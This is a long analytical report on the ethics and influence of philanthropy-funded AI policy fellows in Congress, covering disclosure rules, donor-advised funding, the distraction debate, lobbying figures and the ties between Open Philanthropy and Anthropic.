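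The Office of Personnel Management may extend the Act to "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but a senator's personal staff is not very similar to an agency such as the Library of Congress. The two ethics committees also treat fellows paid by outsiders as covered by the exception for educational programmes, without relying on the Act.

The mistake matters because the two systems restrict different things. An agency can borrow someone for up to two years, extend the assignment for two more, and either repay the home employer or let it cover the cost. The U.S. Code treats a person on such a detail as an employee of the agency under the main criminal laws on conflicts of interest. HUD's *Federal Criminal Conflict of Interest Laws*, a summary for housing department staff, explains that one of those laws forbids federal employees to work on matters that would affect their own or a spouse's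 financial interests.

The criminal law that covers borrowed agency staff deals with money and would not apply to a fellow whose funder wanted a policy for its own sake, though it is a far more serious threat than a congressional ethics manual. Stretton's objection is therefore best supported by the Senate's rules, less by the House's, and very little by the criminal law.

### Who stands behind the payer

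Skaggs objected to the use of an intermediary. He thought Open Philanthropy's funding through Horizon suggested an attempt to mask the programme's ties to the foundation, effective altruism or leading AI companies. He asked people to imagine that AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby, had "some ostensibly arm's-length foundation" paying for foreign policy experts in congressional offices.

The comparison works well in that a lawmaker would want to know who paid for such an expert, even if the advice was excellent, because knowing would affect how closely the office checked the advice. But it is unfair in that AIPAC exists to lobby Congress for a known set of positions, whereas Open Philanthropy funds many causes and, according to Levine, many AI policy groups that do not share its worries.

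"Mask" also implies an intent to conceal, but Open Philanthropy had published the first fellows' names and hosts on its own website. Outsiders could not find out in 2023 how far Horizon still depended on the foundation. Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked what share of Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy, and Levine would not say how much the foundation had spent on the fellows after the first grant.

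The Senate's disclosure form would not have identified Horizon's donors. Supervisors must report the source and amount of a fellow's outside pay when the fellow starts, every quarter after that, and when the fellow leaves. On the Senate Select Committee on Ethics' *Supervisor's Report on Individuals Who Perform Senate Services* (2025), they must give the name and address of the "sponsoring service or organization". For a Horizon fellow, the correct answer is Horizon, and the form has no line for Horizon's donors.

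The Senate Select Committee on Ethics says in its manual that when an umbrella organisation runs a fellowship, the committee looks at every source of funds behind it. Senators are supposed to weigh the interests of donors not named on the public disclosure form.

POGO's 2018 investigation, *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*, describes similar disclosure problems in other programmes. Four fellows correctly named the Asian Pacific American Institute for Congressional Studies as their sponsor on their forms, but the institute had its own sponsors, including Coca-Cola, Wells Fargo and the American Petroleum Institute. Some AAAS fellows wrote "AAAS" on the form when a partner society was paying them.

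POGO compared 230 Senate placements listed in AAAS's alumni directory from 2008 to 2018 with the Senate's public records. It found at least one of the two required forms for 42 percent of them, and both for 30 percent. POGO's *The Insidious (and Totally Legal?) Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress* reported that 27 percent of forms from the period up to 2016 did not name the payer, but POGO later gave 16 percent for the same years. These figures predate Horizon, and nobody has published a similar check on the offices that host its fellows.

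The House required no disclosure, so there was nothing to check. POGO, the National Taxpayers Union and four other groups signed a letter, POGO's *Congress* (2016), asking members to change that. In *Written Testimony before the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress* (2021), TechCongress's founder, Travis Moore, suggested a public register of fellows and their sponsors, mainly so that congressional staff could find the experts already in the building. A register that named only the sponsor would omit the same information as the Senate form.

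### How donor-advised funds obscure Horizon's money

Tax filings only partly show who funds Horizon, an intermediary, because some of its money comes through donor-advised funds. A donor gives money to a charity that manages such funds, takes the tax deduction immediately, and later recommends which organisations should receive grants. The charity makes each grant in its own name, so the public filing lists the charity instead of the donor.

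Grantable, which compiles these filings, lists 13 grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024, worth $30.1 million. About $17.7 million of that, or 59 percent, came through five organisations that manage donor-advised funds, so the filings do not show who originally gave it. Moskovitz and Tuna's organisations, Good Ventures and the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, gave $11.9 million under their own names, which was 96 percent of the rest. All other donors together gave about $455,000.

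In 2023, nearly all of Horizon's money came openly from Good Ventures. Good Ventures does not appear in the 2024 records, which show 97 percent of $11.5 million coming through donor-advised funds. Horizon may have found new donors, as it says it has, or the couple behind Good Ventures may have started giving through a donor-advised fund.

The filings for 2022 make the second possibility plausible. Open Philanthropy made grants to launch Horizon that year, but the filings list only $100,000 under the foundation's name, alongside $6.5 million from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a large manager of such accounts. Some of the launch money may well have passed through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The stated purposes of the grants do not help identify the source, and the entry for the largest grant of 2024, $7.5 million, gives its purpose as "HEALTH".

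None of this is evidence of a plan to hide anyone, since donor-advised funds are common and the donor usually chooses to use one. But a senator's office could not apply the ethics manual's test to a Horizon fellow from public records and would have to ask Horizon. Horizon must know who its large donors are, because its policy is to turn away donors who seem to want particular policy outcomes. It could answer Skaggs by publishing their names and the amounts they gave.

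### The AAAS fellows and the AI companies

The AAAS programme that Levine and Zwetsloot cited as a precedent soon became a harder case than their own, because technology companies helped fund its AI fellows. In October 2023 AAAS placed six of these fellows in Congress as a "rapid response cohort". They went to Heinrich and Rounds, who already had Horizon fellows, to Senators Ron Wyden, Bill Cassidy and Mark Kelly, and to the Senate Banking Committee. About 35 percent of the money came from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia, according to AAAS. The rest came from foundations, nonprofits and individuals.

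The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who still advised Microsoft's chief executive and also advised OpenAI. Mundie told Bordelon that he had proposed it to the head of AAAS over dinner in July and then written to friends who ran technology companies. He said he had acted entirely on his own. AAAS said the companies had no say in choosing the fellows or their offices. Corporate funding was unusual for AAAS, whose main fellowship gets most of its money from the federal government, science foundations and nonprofits.

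All three steps of Stretton's argument fit this case better than they fit Horizon. The companies would have to obey whatever Congress passed, so they have an interest whether or not a policy preference counts as one. Stretton objected to the arrangement, comparing it to Bank of America or Chase paying for staff on the Banking Committee.

The Senate's written rules are less clear. One version of the test applies when a single company or industry provides most of the money, and the fellows would pass it because the AI industry's share is only 35 percent. They would fail the broader version, which has no threshold. An organiser could pass the narrower test just by mixing company money with enough money from elsewhere.

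Horizon was one of the other contributors. Zwetsloot said it had given AAAS $150,000 in "leftover general funds" because Congress urgently needed AI expertise. Some of that money had probably gone from Moskovitz and Tuna to Horizon, then to AAAS, and then to the fellows. The Senate form would list only AAAS. The grant became public because Zwetsloot told a reporter about it.

### TechCongress and the refusal of corporate money

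TechCongress grew out of the same worry about company influence. About a decade earlier, Moore was a congressional aide working on a cybersecurity bill. Nobody in Congress could answer his technical questions, so he had to ask a large technology company, which made him "deeply uncomfortable". He founded TechCongress with money from Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn. By late 2023 it had been an independent nonprofit for two years, taking no corporate money and relying on philanthropies such as the Knight and Ford foundations. Its fellows were then working on AI policy for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and Senator John Thune.

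Refusing corporate money removes the financial conflict but does not satisfy Stretton's rule as he stated it, because large foundations also have policy interests. Under the Senate manual's visiting professor example, a foundation that pays even part of a fellow's costs can limit the fellow's work.

TechCongress seems less likely to create conflicts of interest than the early Horizon programme was. It recruits people with a general interest in technology policy, and Moore called it "a red flag" when an applicant wanted to work only on AI. No single donor's cause matches everything the fellows work on. Horizon began with one donor, a short list of technologies, and recruits who shared the donor's interest in them. The match between a donor's cause, the fellows' subjects and the fellows' own interests seems a better guide to the risk than whether the donor is a company or a charity.

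### Ben Buchanan and the limits of following the salary

The government reimbursed Georgetown for Ben Buchanan's salary while he advised the Biden White House, so taxpayers ultimately paid for his work. The second step of Stretton's argument, that the interested funder pays the person doing the work, therefore fails in Buchanan's case.

Any remaining conflict of interest would have to come from Buchanan's past at CSET, the think tank that Open Philanthropy funded, and the university job he was on leave from. Those ties could influence someone as much as a salary. But nearly every academic who enters government has similar ties, and the Intergovernmental Personnel Act exists to bring such people in. Buchanan made this point to the Washington Examiner, adding that both Biden and Trump had used the law to hire AI experts.

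A White House case from 2022 is closer to what Stretton feared. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022), an analysis for the privacy group EPIC, describes reporting that Schmidt Futures, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had indirectly paid the salaries of staff at the White House science office. Schmidt had large investments in AI companies. The office's lawyers urged one staff member to withdraw from a fellowship that Schmidt's organisation funded. EPIC objected a year and a half before the first press attacks on Horizon, which makes it harder to dismiss the complaint about outside money as a way to attack effective altruists.

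### Senator Banks and the GAIN AI Act

Senator Jim Banks's office had hosted a Horizon fellow, but it did not answer the Washington Examiner's question about whether the fellow had helped shape the GAIN AI Act, Banks's bill on chip sales.

POGO's older investigations include an example of better evidence. When an energy bill passed the Senate in 2016, Senator Lisa Murkowski publicly thanked a fellow by name for working on it. The fellow's disclosure form listed $60,000 from the American Nuclear Society, which had lobbied on a nuclear measure that the Senate added to the bill. The fellow had also written on the society's blog about working on the bill and its amendments. POGO still could not establish which sections the fellow had handled, and it claimed only an apparent conflict. The society said it kept an arm's-length relationship with its fellows and complied with ethics laws.

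There is no public thanks, blog post or named witness for Banks's fellow. It is also less clear than in 2022 who the interested funder is, because so much of Horizon's later money came through donor-advised funds. If the office filed the Senate's form, the filing would name Horizon and give the fellow's pay and weekly hours, but the form has no question about what the fellow worked on.

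## Whether the money drew attention away from present harms

In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Deborah Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian argue that Congress devotes little time to technology, that people funded by Open Philanthropy fill that time with talk of extinction, and that lawmakers therefore neglect bias, misinformation, privacy and copyright. They would probably have objected to Open Philanthropy's network even if every fellowship had followed every ethics rule, because they were worried about how Congress would use its time.

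Venkatasubramanian said there was a feeling that advocates had "one shot" before Congress lost interest. If so, a law about extinction would use up that chance. Raji expected the focus on existential dangers to produce "fundamentally inappropriate" policies, so in her view Congress could pass a law and still waste its chance. Both also suspected that this focus would suit the leading AI companies.

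The complaint was common well beyond Washington. In June 2023 the journal *Nature* ran an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how public debate handles risk, responds to that editorial.

### What lawmakers said they were hearing

Two Democrats in Congress made similar observations in Politico's December 2023 article on effective altruists, reposted elsewhere as *DC vs. Silicon Valley*. One of them, Senator Cory Booker, said he worried about existential dangers but was struck by how few Americans realised that AI was already sorting job applications and choosing the adverts on their phones.

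Representative Ted Lieu spoke to Politico minutes after an advocate from the Future of Life Institute, a safety group, had urged him to restrict open-source AI models. He thought people who warned of extinction were sincere, but he wondered why groups with tech funding never pressed him about present harms as well. He said "very few" of them asked him to regulate facial recognition because of its bias.

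Lieu's remark is the more useful of the two because it describes what reached a lawmaker's office, though it is only one member's impression of one set of groups. Lieu had introduced a bill to limit police use of facial recognition in 2022, so he knew about the subject despite the groups' silence on it. Other members openly resisted the message about extinction. Valerie Foushee, the senior Democrat on a House Science subcommittee, called such risks "distractions pulled from the world of science fiction".

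Some senators were more receptive. After a September 2023 hearing with witnesses from RAND and CSET, both of which had large Open Philanthropy grants, Mitt Romney said the testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", wording that suggests he was already frightened.

### How the foundation, RAND and an ally replied

Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, told Politico it was a mistake to treat the foundation's focus on catastrophe as "a dismissal of all other research". He said a broad range of experts now recognised existential risk from AI, and that data on catastrophes is scarce because they have not happened yet. He added that people had derided the foundation's work on pandemics as speculative until COVID arrived.

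Congressional attention is scarce, and the foundation's grantees were getting a good deal of it. Berger disputed the critics' further assumption that extinction risk is too speculative to deserve the time. If he is right, Congress should spend time on it even if other subjects get less.

RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, rejected the idea that attention to catastrophe leads to neglect of everything else. He said analysts "can, and should" discuss both at once. But Venkatasubramanian was talking about Congress, and the Senate cannot add weeks to its calendar for each new subject the way a think tank can add researchers.

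Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation and an ally of effective altruists, also said that Washington could and should work on both kinds of risk. He disputed that all the money was on one side, claiming that billions of dollars had gone into "woke" politics over three years. But in the same conversation he called questions about racial bias in facial recognition a "major distraction" from regulating AI. That description assumes attention is limited, so Hammond had in effect accepted the critics' premise while disagreeing with them about which subject was wasting Congress's time.

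### Whether attention is scarce

Later evidence supports the critics' view that policymakers' attention is scarce. In Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the public affairs firm Monument Advocacy said that Congress has "limited bandwidth" and had started to treat everything from jobs to children's online safety as an AI issue. He thought AI had "effectively frozen" progress on other technology issues.

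According to the same article, debates about national security and AI infrastructure had overshadowed older fights about privacy and social media. The White House's wish to see AI companies succeed had also largely drowned out discussion of how to regulate the most advanced models, which was the safety groups' main subject. So privacy did lose attention, as Raji feared, but the attention went to chips, data centres and competition with other countries.

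Privacy legislation had also been failing for years before the risk of human extinction from AI became a mainstream topic in Washington. In July 2022 a House committee approved a comprehensive privacy bill by 53 votes to 2, but the bill never reached the House floor. The later failure of a similar bill can therefore be explained without Open Philanthropy's influence.

Members of Congress can introduce as many bills as they like. The American Action Forum, a think tank, lists at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress and classes about half of them as efforts to mitigate harms, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Attention becomes scarce later, when committee chairs and party leaders decide which bills get a vote. If concern about extinction displaced anything, it would have done so at that stage.

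### Experiments on whether extinction talk distracts people

The best direct test of distraction was conducted on members of the public. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They found all the participants through Prolific, a company that pays people to take surveys, and balanced the samples for gender and ideology.

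One group of participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential threat. A second group read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in subject.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first study, Hoes and Gilardi asked how capable AI was of causing each outcome. They came to think that this question mixed up two things, so in the second study they asked separately how likely an outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. They used all three measures in the third study.

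The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, in both studies that used the scale. The table shows their effect on ratings of immediate harms. The adjusted p-value is corrected for the large number of hypotheses in the project, and researchers usually treat an effect as real only if this value is below 0.05.

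| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
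| Their impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven effects are positive, the opposite of what distraction would produce, but only one of them is statistically solid. The one negative effect, a fall in perceived impact in the second study, narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. It deserves some weight, but it did not reappear in the larger third study. Participants still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, even after reading about extinction.

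Some people have overstated this result. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, concluded that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Emma Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

Public opinion is also a poor substitute for the agenda of Congress. Survey participants can rate every danger at nine out of ten without giving anything up, while a Senate leader with a few free weeks of floor time has to choose. The agenda depends on a small number of people, and the critics were worried about months of briefings to those people and their staff, which reading five headlines once only weakly imitates. One unnamed researcher in Washington told Politico that the safety message worked through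 repetition, by "having that messaging constantly in your face".

In their experiments, Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that stories about extinction make voters care less about present harms such as biased hiring software. This is evidence against the idea that such stories indirectly reduce pressure on lawmakers to regulate those harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that extinction messages have failed to mobilise the public for long, while messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern about AI. A safety group that wanted voters to call their senators would therefore have good reason to talk about present harms.

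### How much the safety groups spent on lobbying

Lobbying reports allow a partial check on Raji's view that the effective altruists outmatched civil society groups. Before late 2023, most safety groups did not formally lobby. Bordelon reported in *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* that the Center for AI Safety and the Center for AI Policy both registered their first lobbyists late that year. Each spent close to $100,000 in the year's last three months.

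The five largest technology companies spent about $17 million a quarter on lobbying in 2022. That figure covers all their lobbying, including on taxes and antitrust, so it overstates what they spent on AI. But even a tenth of it would be more than eight times the two safety groups' combined spending.

The AI start-ups were then much closer in size to the safety groups. In 2023, its first year of lobbying, Anthropic spent $210,000 on it, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. It spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

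OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, POGO found. Meta spent another $5.9 million, the most of any large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Issue One, a group that campaigns on money in politics, counted 324 lobbyists paid by six companies, including these four, in the previous quarter.

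The safety groups' figures are much smaller and mostly older. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) declared $230,000 for the third quarter of 2024, and its spending would have had to grow more than thirtyfold to match that of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia two years later. The Center for AI Policy spent $77,591 in the first quarter of 2025, according to Legis1, a service that tracks lobbying. Open Philanthropy's own lobbying arm, the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, filed two reports of $110,000 each for the second quarter of 2026. Neither report listed a subject, and the foundation has many causes besides AI, so this money may have been unrelated to AI.

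Company money goes to both sides of the argument. Anthropic lobbies on AI safety standards, among other things. It also gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that favours stronger oversight and says it has raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI developers and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups linked to the industry before the 2026 midterm elections. It lists Anthropic as a donor, so the total probably includes some money for candidates who want more regulation.

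Civil rights groups did not obviously spend less on lobbying than safety groups. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, which works on algorithmic bias and surveillance among many other issues, reported $1.8 million in lobbying in 2025, according to an OpenSecrets analysis carried in Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying, AI Is Now a Major*. Americans for Responsible Innovation would have spent about half as much in a year at its 2024 rate. Microsoft spent $10.1 million, far more than either.

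These figures show that safety groups did not dominate lobbying on AI. They are much less useful for judging Raji's complaint, because lobbying reports leave out fellowships and think tank grants, which were the network's main channels in 2023. Robin Hanson, an economist and former effective altruist, called the money for AI fellows and staff "overwhelmingly lopsided". The other camp had wealthy donors too. On 1 November 2023, ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, announced plans to give more than $200 million to work on AI in the public interest. Open Philanthropy had already spent at least $330 million on AI risk.

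Advice can also bring more influence than the money spent on it would suggest. Varun Krovi, who ran government relations for the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, said in ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* that answering technical questions builds trust because the lobbyist is not asking for a vote. Critics could argue that fellows build trust in the same way, but companies used this method on a far larger scale. The top lobbyist for a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI described education as "the primary thing that we do", and lobbyists and academics agreed that Congress was hearing mostly from industry.

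If the safety groups did capture Congress's attention, they soon lost some of it. In early 2023, Lieu said that advanced AI "freaked" him out. In 2024, after IBM, Meta and others had campaigned against strict safety rules, he told Politico that being scared was not enough and that he would need to know the specific threat before legislating. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chaired the House AI task force, called licensing "the wrong path". One researcher in Washington had said in 2023 that scary claims can impress a policymaker for a meeting or two, but that the effect fades if the policymaker isn't given something to do.

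### The Senate roadmap and the shadow report

In May 2024 Chuck Schumer, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young published *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, their roadmap for AI policy in the Senate. It is a good test of the critics' argument because Heinrich, Rounds and Young had all hosted Horizon fellows. If the fellows had pushed present harms off the agenda, those harms should be missing from the roadmap.

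Extinction was a small part of the programme at the nine Insight Forums that led to the roadmap. Schumer's office titled one forum "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Others covered jobs, elections, privacy and liability, copyright and transparency, and the use of AI in areas like housing, health and finance.

The text has a similar balance. Its most prominent request was for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-defence AI research and development. The senators supported a comprehensive privacy law and asked committees to look for gaps in how existing law deals with bias. On catastrophic risk, they asked committees to decide when developers should have to test a model before releasing it. They also wanted a better definition of artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work, and an estimate of how likely and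 how dangerous it is. They did not propose licensing advanced models, the policy critics most associated with the network.

Nearly everything in the roadmap was a suggestion to committees, with no bill text and no deadline. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, and other civil society groups responded with a "shadow report", *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat*. They argued that the senators had held their meetings in private, listened too much to technology executives, and offered the industry public money without enforceable rules. They wanted Congress to protect people from discrimination, surveillance and abuse at work, and to restrain the largest companies.

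The shadow report therefore agrees with Raji and Venkatasubramanian that present harms got too little attention, but it mainly blames the companies. That explanation better fits the roadmap, which put spending on innovation first and called for further study of both camps' concerns. A fellow may still have helped get the passage on artificial general intelligence into the roadmap, but no public evidence links any passage to a fellow.

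President Biden's October 2023 executive order is similar evidence. RAND's influence on its safety section is the best-documented case of Open Philanthropy grantees affecting policy, but the order also had sections on civil rights, privacy and workers. This is only modest evidence about Congress, because a president can add a section to an order more easily than the Senate can find time for another bill. It does show that the administration could take catastrophic risk seriously and still address other issues.

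### Which AI bills became law

By the time of the ABC News article in 2024, no bill to regulate AI was moving through Congress, and lobbyists counted this as a success. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, said the lobbyists' constant theme was that Congress should not copy the European Union's AI law. This record is almost the opposite of what should have happened if concern about extinction had used up Congress's one chance to legislate on AI, since Congress would then have passed a law about extinction and nothing on present harms.

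The most prominent AI measure to pass since then deals with an existing harm. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the safety groups, lobbied on the bill, according to Legis1.

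The act only partly supports the claim that Congress could do both. It was narrow and popular, passed the House 409 to 2 and had Meta's support. The harms Raji listed are harder to legislate on, because rules about bias, privacy and copyright would impose costs on many more companies. As of late 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed a general privacy law, a ban on algorithmic discrimination or a rule on using copyrighted work to train AI. It does not appear to have passed a licensing law either. In October 2026, POGO was still writing about "the prospect of greater regulation".

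Congress has also put AI provisions into its annual defence acts, mostly about how the military buys and uses the technology. The act for fiscal year 2026 required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence. This is about as close as the safety groups' concerns came to being written into federal law, and it covers the Pentagon's planning rather than what companies may build. Negotiators left the GAIN AI Act, Senator Banks's bill on chip sales, out of the final text.

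The critics were largely right that Congress would neglect bias, privacy and copyright, but probably wrong about the cause. Nothing the safety groups wanted took the place of laws on those issues. Corporate opposition and Congress's long habit of not passing technology bills explain the outcome better, since both also held back the safety groups' proposals.

Attention could have shifted away from present harms without changing which bills passed. A senator's aide who spent the autumn of 2023 on bioweapons would have had less time for a bill on hiring software, but that bill might have failed anyway. Measuring any such shift would require records of how offices divided their staff time and hearings, and nobody has published them.

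Critics could also get laws passed in the states. Thirty-eight states enacted AI laws in 2025, according to Legis1, and Congress twice refused that year to override state rules.

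## Whether safety rules would favour the leading AI companies

Raji and Venkatasubramanian also suspected that the rules safety groups wanted would protect the few companies already ahead in AI. They worried most about the licensing of advanced models. Politico's first article suggested a motive: people at the top of Open Philanthropy had investments, board seats or family at companies that might benefit.

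Regulatory capture means shaping rules to serve the companies they should restrain, and it can happen without any corrupt motive. A donor's financial ties to AI companies therefore don't determine whether the rules that donor supports would favour them. Someone who owns no shares could accidentally back a rule that entrenches the leading companies, while a shareholder could support one that costs the company money.

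### The ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

According to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana, in 2016. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million the next year. Mike Levine, the foundation's spokesman, said the grant was for safety work and bought no shares. But the foundation had influence at OpenAI through its co-founder Holden Karnofsky, who sat on the company's board from 2017 to 2021, according to Mathews and Goldman's *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* (2025).

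Moskovitz later fell out with OpenAI's leaders as the organisation became more of a business, according to the opening of a New York Times article reproduced in Jacobine (2026), *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*.

The ties to Anthropic were closer. Moskovitz invested in the company's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. By October 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI policy, was one of Anthropic's four directors. Karnofsky, the foundation's director of AI strategy, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once shared a home with her brother Dario, the chief executive. Jason Matheny of RAND had just joined the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors.

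Two of those links have ended. Matheny left the trust in December 2023. Anthropic said Muehlhauser stepped down from the board in May 2024 to concentrate on Open Philanthropy. None of the seven directors Anthropic listed when Vas Narasimhan joined the board is from the foundation. Levine had said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company.

Karnofsky, formerly at Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its models. He led the rewriting of that policy in February 2026, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. He has publicly disclosed a financial interest in OpenAI and Anthropic through his wife.

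That interest is now very large. Transformer cites a Forbes estimate that each of Anthropic's seven founders owned about 1.8 percent of the company, which would have been worth almost $7 billion at its February 2026 valuation. All seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Daniela Amodei also chairs the board. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, a company the founders jointly hold has 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters.

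Moskovitz told Politico in 2023 that any returns from Anthropic would go back into philanthropy. In early 2025 he and his wife moved their whole stake into a nonprofit. Coacci (2025) valued the stake at $500 million in *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife*. Levine told The New York Times that the couple did this to avoid profiting personally from selling the shares, but would not name the nonprofit. The Washington Examiner called the nonprofit Moskovitz's own charity and said the aim was to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

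Investors valued Anthropic at about $60 billion in January 2025. If the $500 million figure dates from about then, the couple gave up a little under 1 percent of the company. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as now a $1 trillion public company, so the same fraction would be worth about $8 billion, before subtracting any dilution from shares issued since. The couple gave up a great deal of money, but the nonprofit will have more to spend if Anthropic does well, and outsiders cannot check whether it funds work on AI policy while its name is secret.

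Anthropic's newly wealthy staff may also create a tie in the other direction by donating to Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, calls the foundation a favourite of Anthropic executives and expects it to be one of the two main channels for donations from Anthropic and OpenAI staff. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, replied that it was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and said that you don't necessarily want companies regulating themselves. But if Anthropic's staff become large donors, the foundation will depend partly on people whose wealth depends on the company's success.

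Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* would not do much about this. Its public summary has no rule about what donors own. The policy requires staff who recommend grants to disclose family ties, close friendships and financial interests, and the foundation's lawyers may then ask them to withdraw from a decision. It also restricts share trading and discourages staff from sitting on nonprofit boards. These rules are sensible for staff conflicts, such as when an employee's spouse works at a grantee.

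Some of the groups that might receive the money have been stricter. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Transformer disclosed in the article that it gets most of its own funding from Coefficient Giving.

### Profit or a shared outlook

If the network were motivated by profit, which Levine denied, one would expect it to support whatever made Anthropic more valuable, whereas if its members shared a belief that advanced AI is dangerous, one would expect them to sometimes support things that would hurt the company.

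The dates support Levine. Open Philanthropy was already funding AI safety in 2015, six years before Moskovitz could have bought a share in Anthropic. On 19 November 2026, the day the shares went on sale, Moskovitz said in a statement to The New York Times that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. That is hard to reconcile with trying to raise the share price. He risked little by saying it, because he no longer stood to gain from the shares, but he had given up that gain voluntarily in 2025.

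The evidence is weaker for the foundation as a whole. In 2023 the household of one of its most senior people had a stake in Anthropic, an obvious financial interest that Levine's denial on behalf of "our grantees" and funders left out. Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group because the foundation serves Anthropic's interests. A refusal is poor evidence of that, since foundations turn down most applicants and may doubt that protest works. Critics would still watch such decisions, because a group that wants AI development to stop directly threatens Anthropic's business.

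A shared outlook between the foundation and Anthropic is much easier to establish. Anthropic co-founders Dario Amodei and Jack Clark have both signed a pledge, popular among effective altruists, to give away at least a tenth of their income. Transformer counted nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. The foundation and the company drew on the same small group of people, some of whom had lived together, so they very likely came to agree about a lot.

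The Washington Examiner points out that Anthropic asked the Trump administration to keep the limits on chip exports to China that Ben Buchanan, formerly of CSET, had helped design. Either a wish to hold back its Chinese competitors or a sincere fear of China having powerful AI would explain Anthropic's request. Buchanan and many people with no stake in any AI company have expressed the same fear.

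Critics might reasonably say that the distinction doesn't help the public much. People who trust Anthropic because they know and like its founders may favour rules that suit it, without thinking about money. Moving shares into a charity doesn't address that bias. In a 2026 post that Transformer quotes, Karnofsky argued for ways to get companies to do more things that reduce risk but "don't slow them down". He may be right about what is achievable, but one would also expect someone inside a fast-growing AI company to find that argument persuasive.

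### Raji's argument and Levine's reply

In 2023, people whose organisations received Open Philanthropy grants were promoting AI licensing. That April, Jeff Alstott of RAND emailed a detailed licensing plan to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations founded by the eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar. The plan was meant to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI systems. Alstott wrote that he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesman said that Alstott wanted it kept private because it was unfinished, and that RAND's rules prevent donors from influencing its conclusions.

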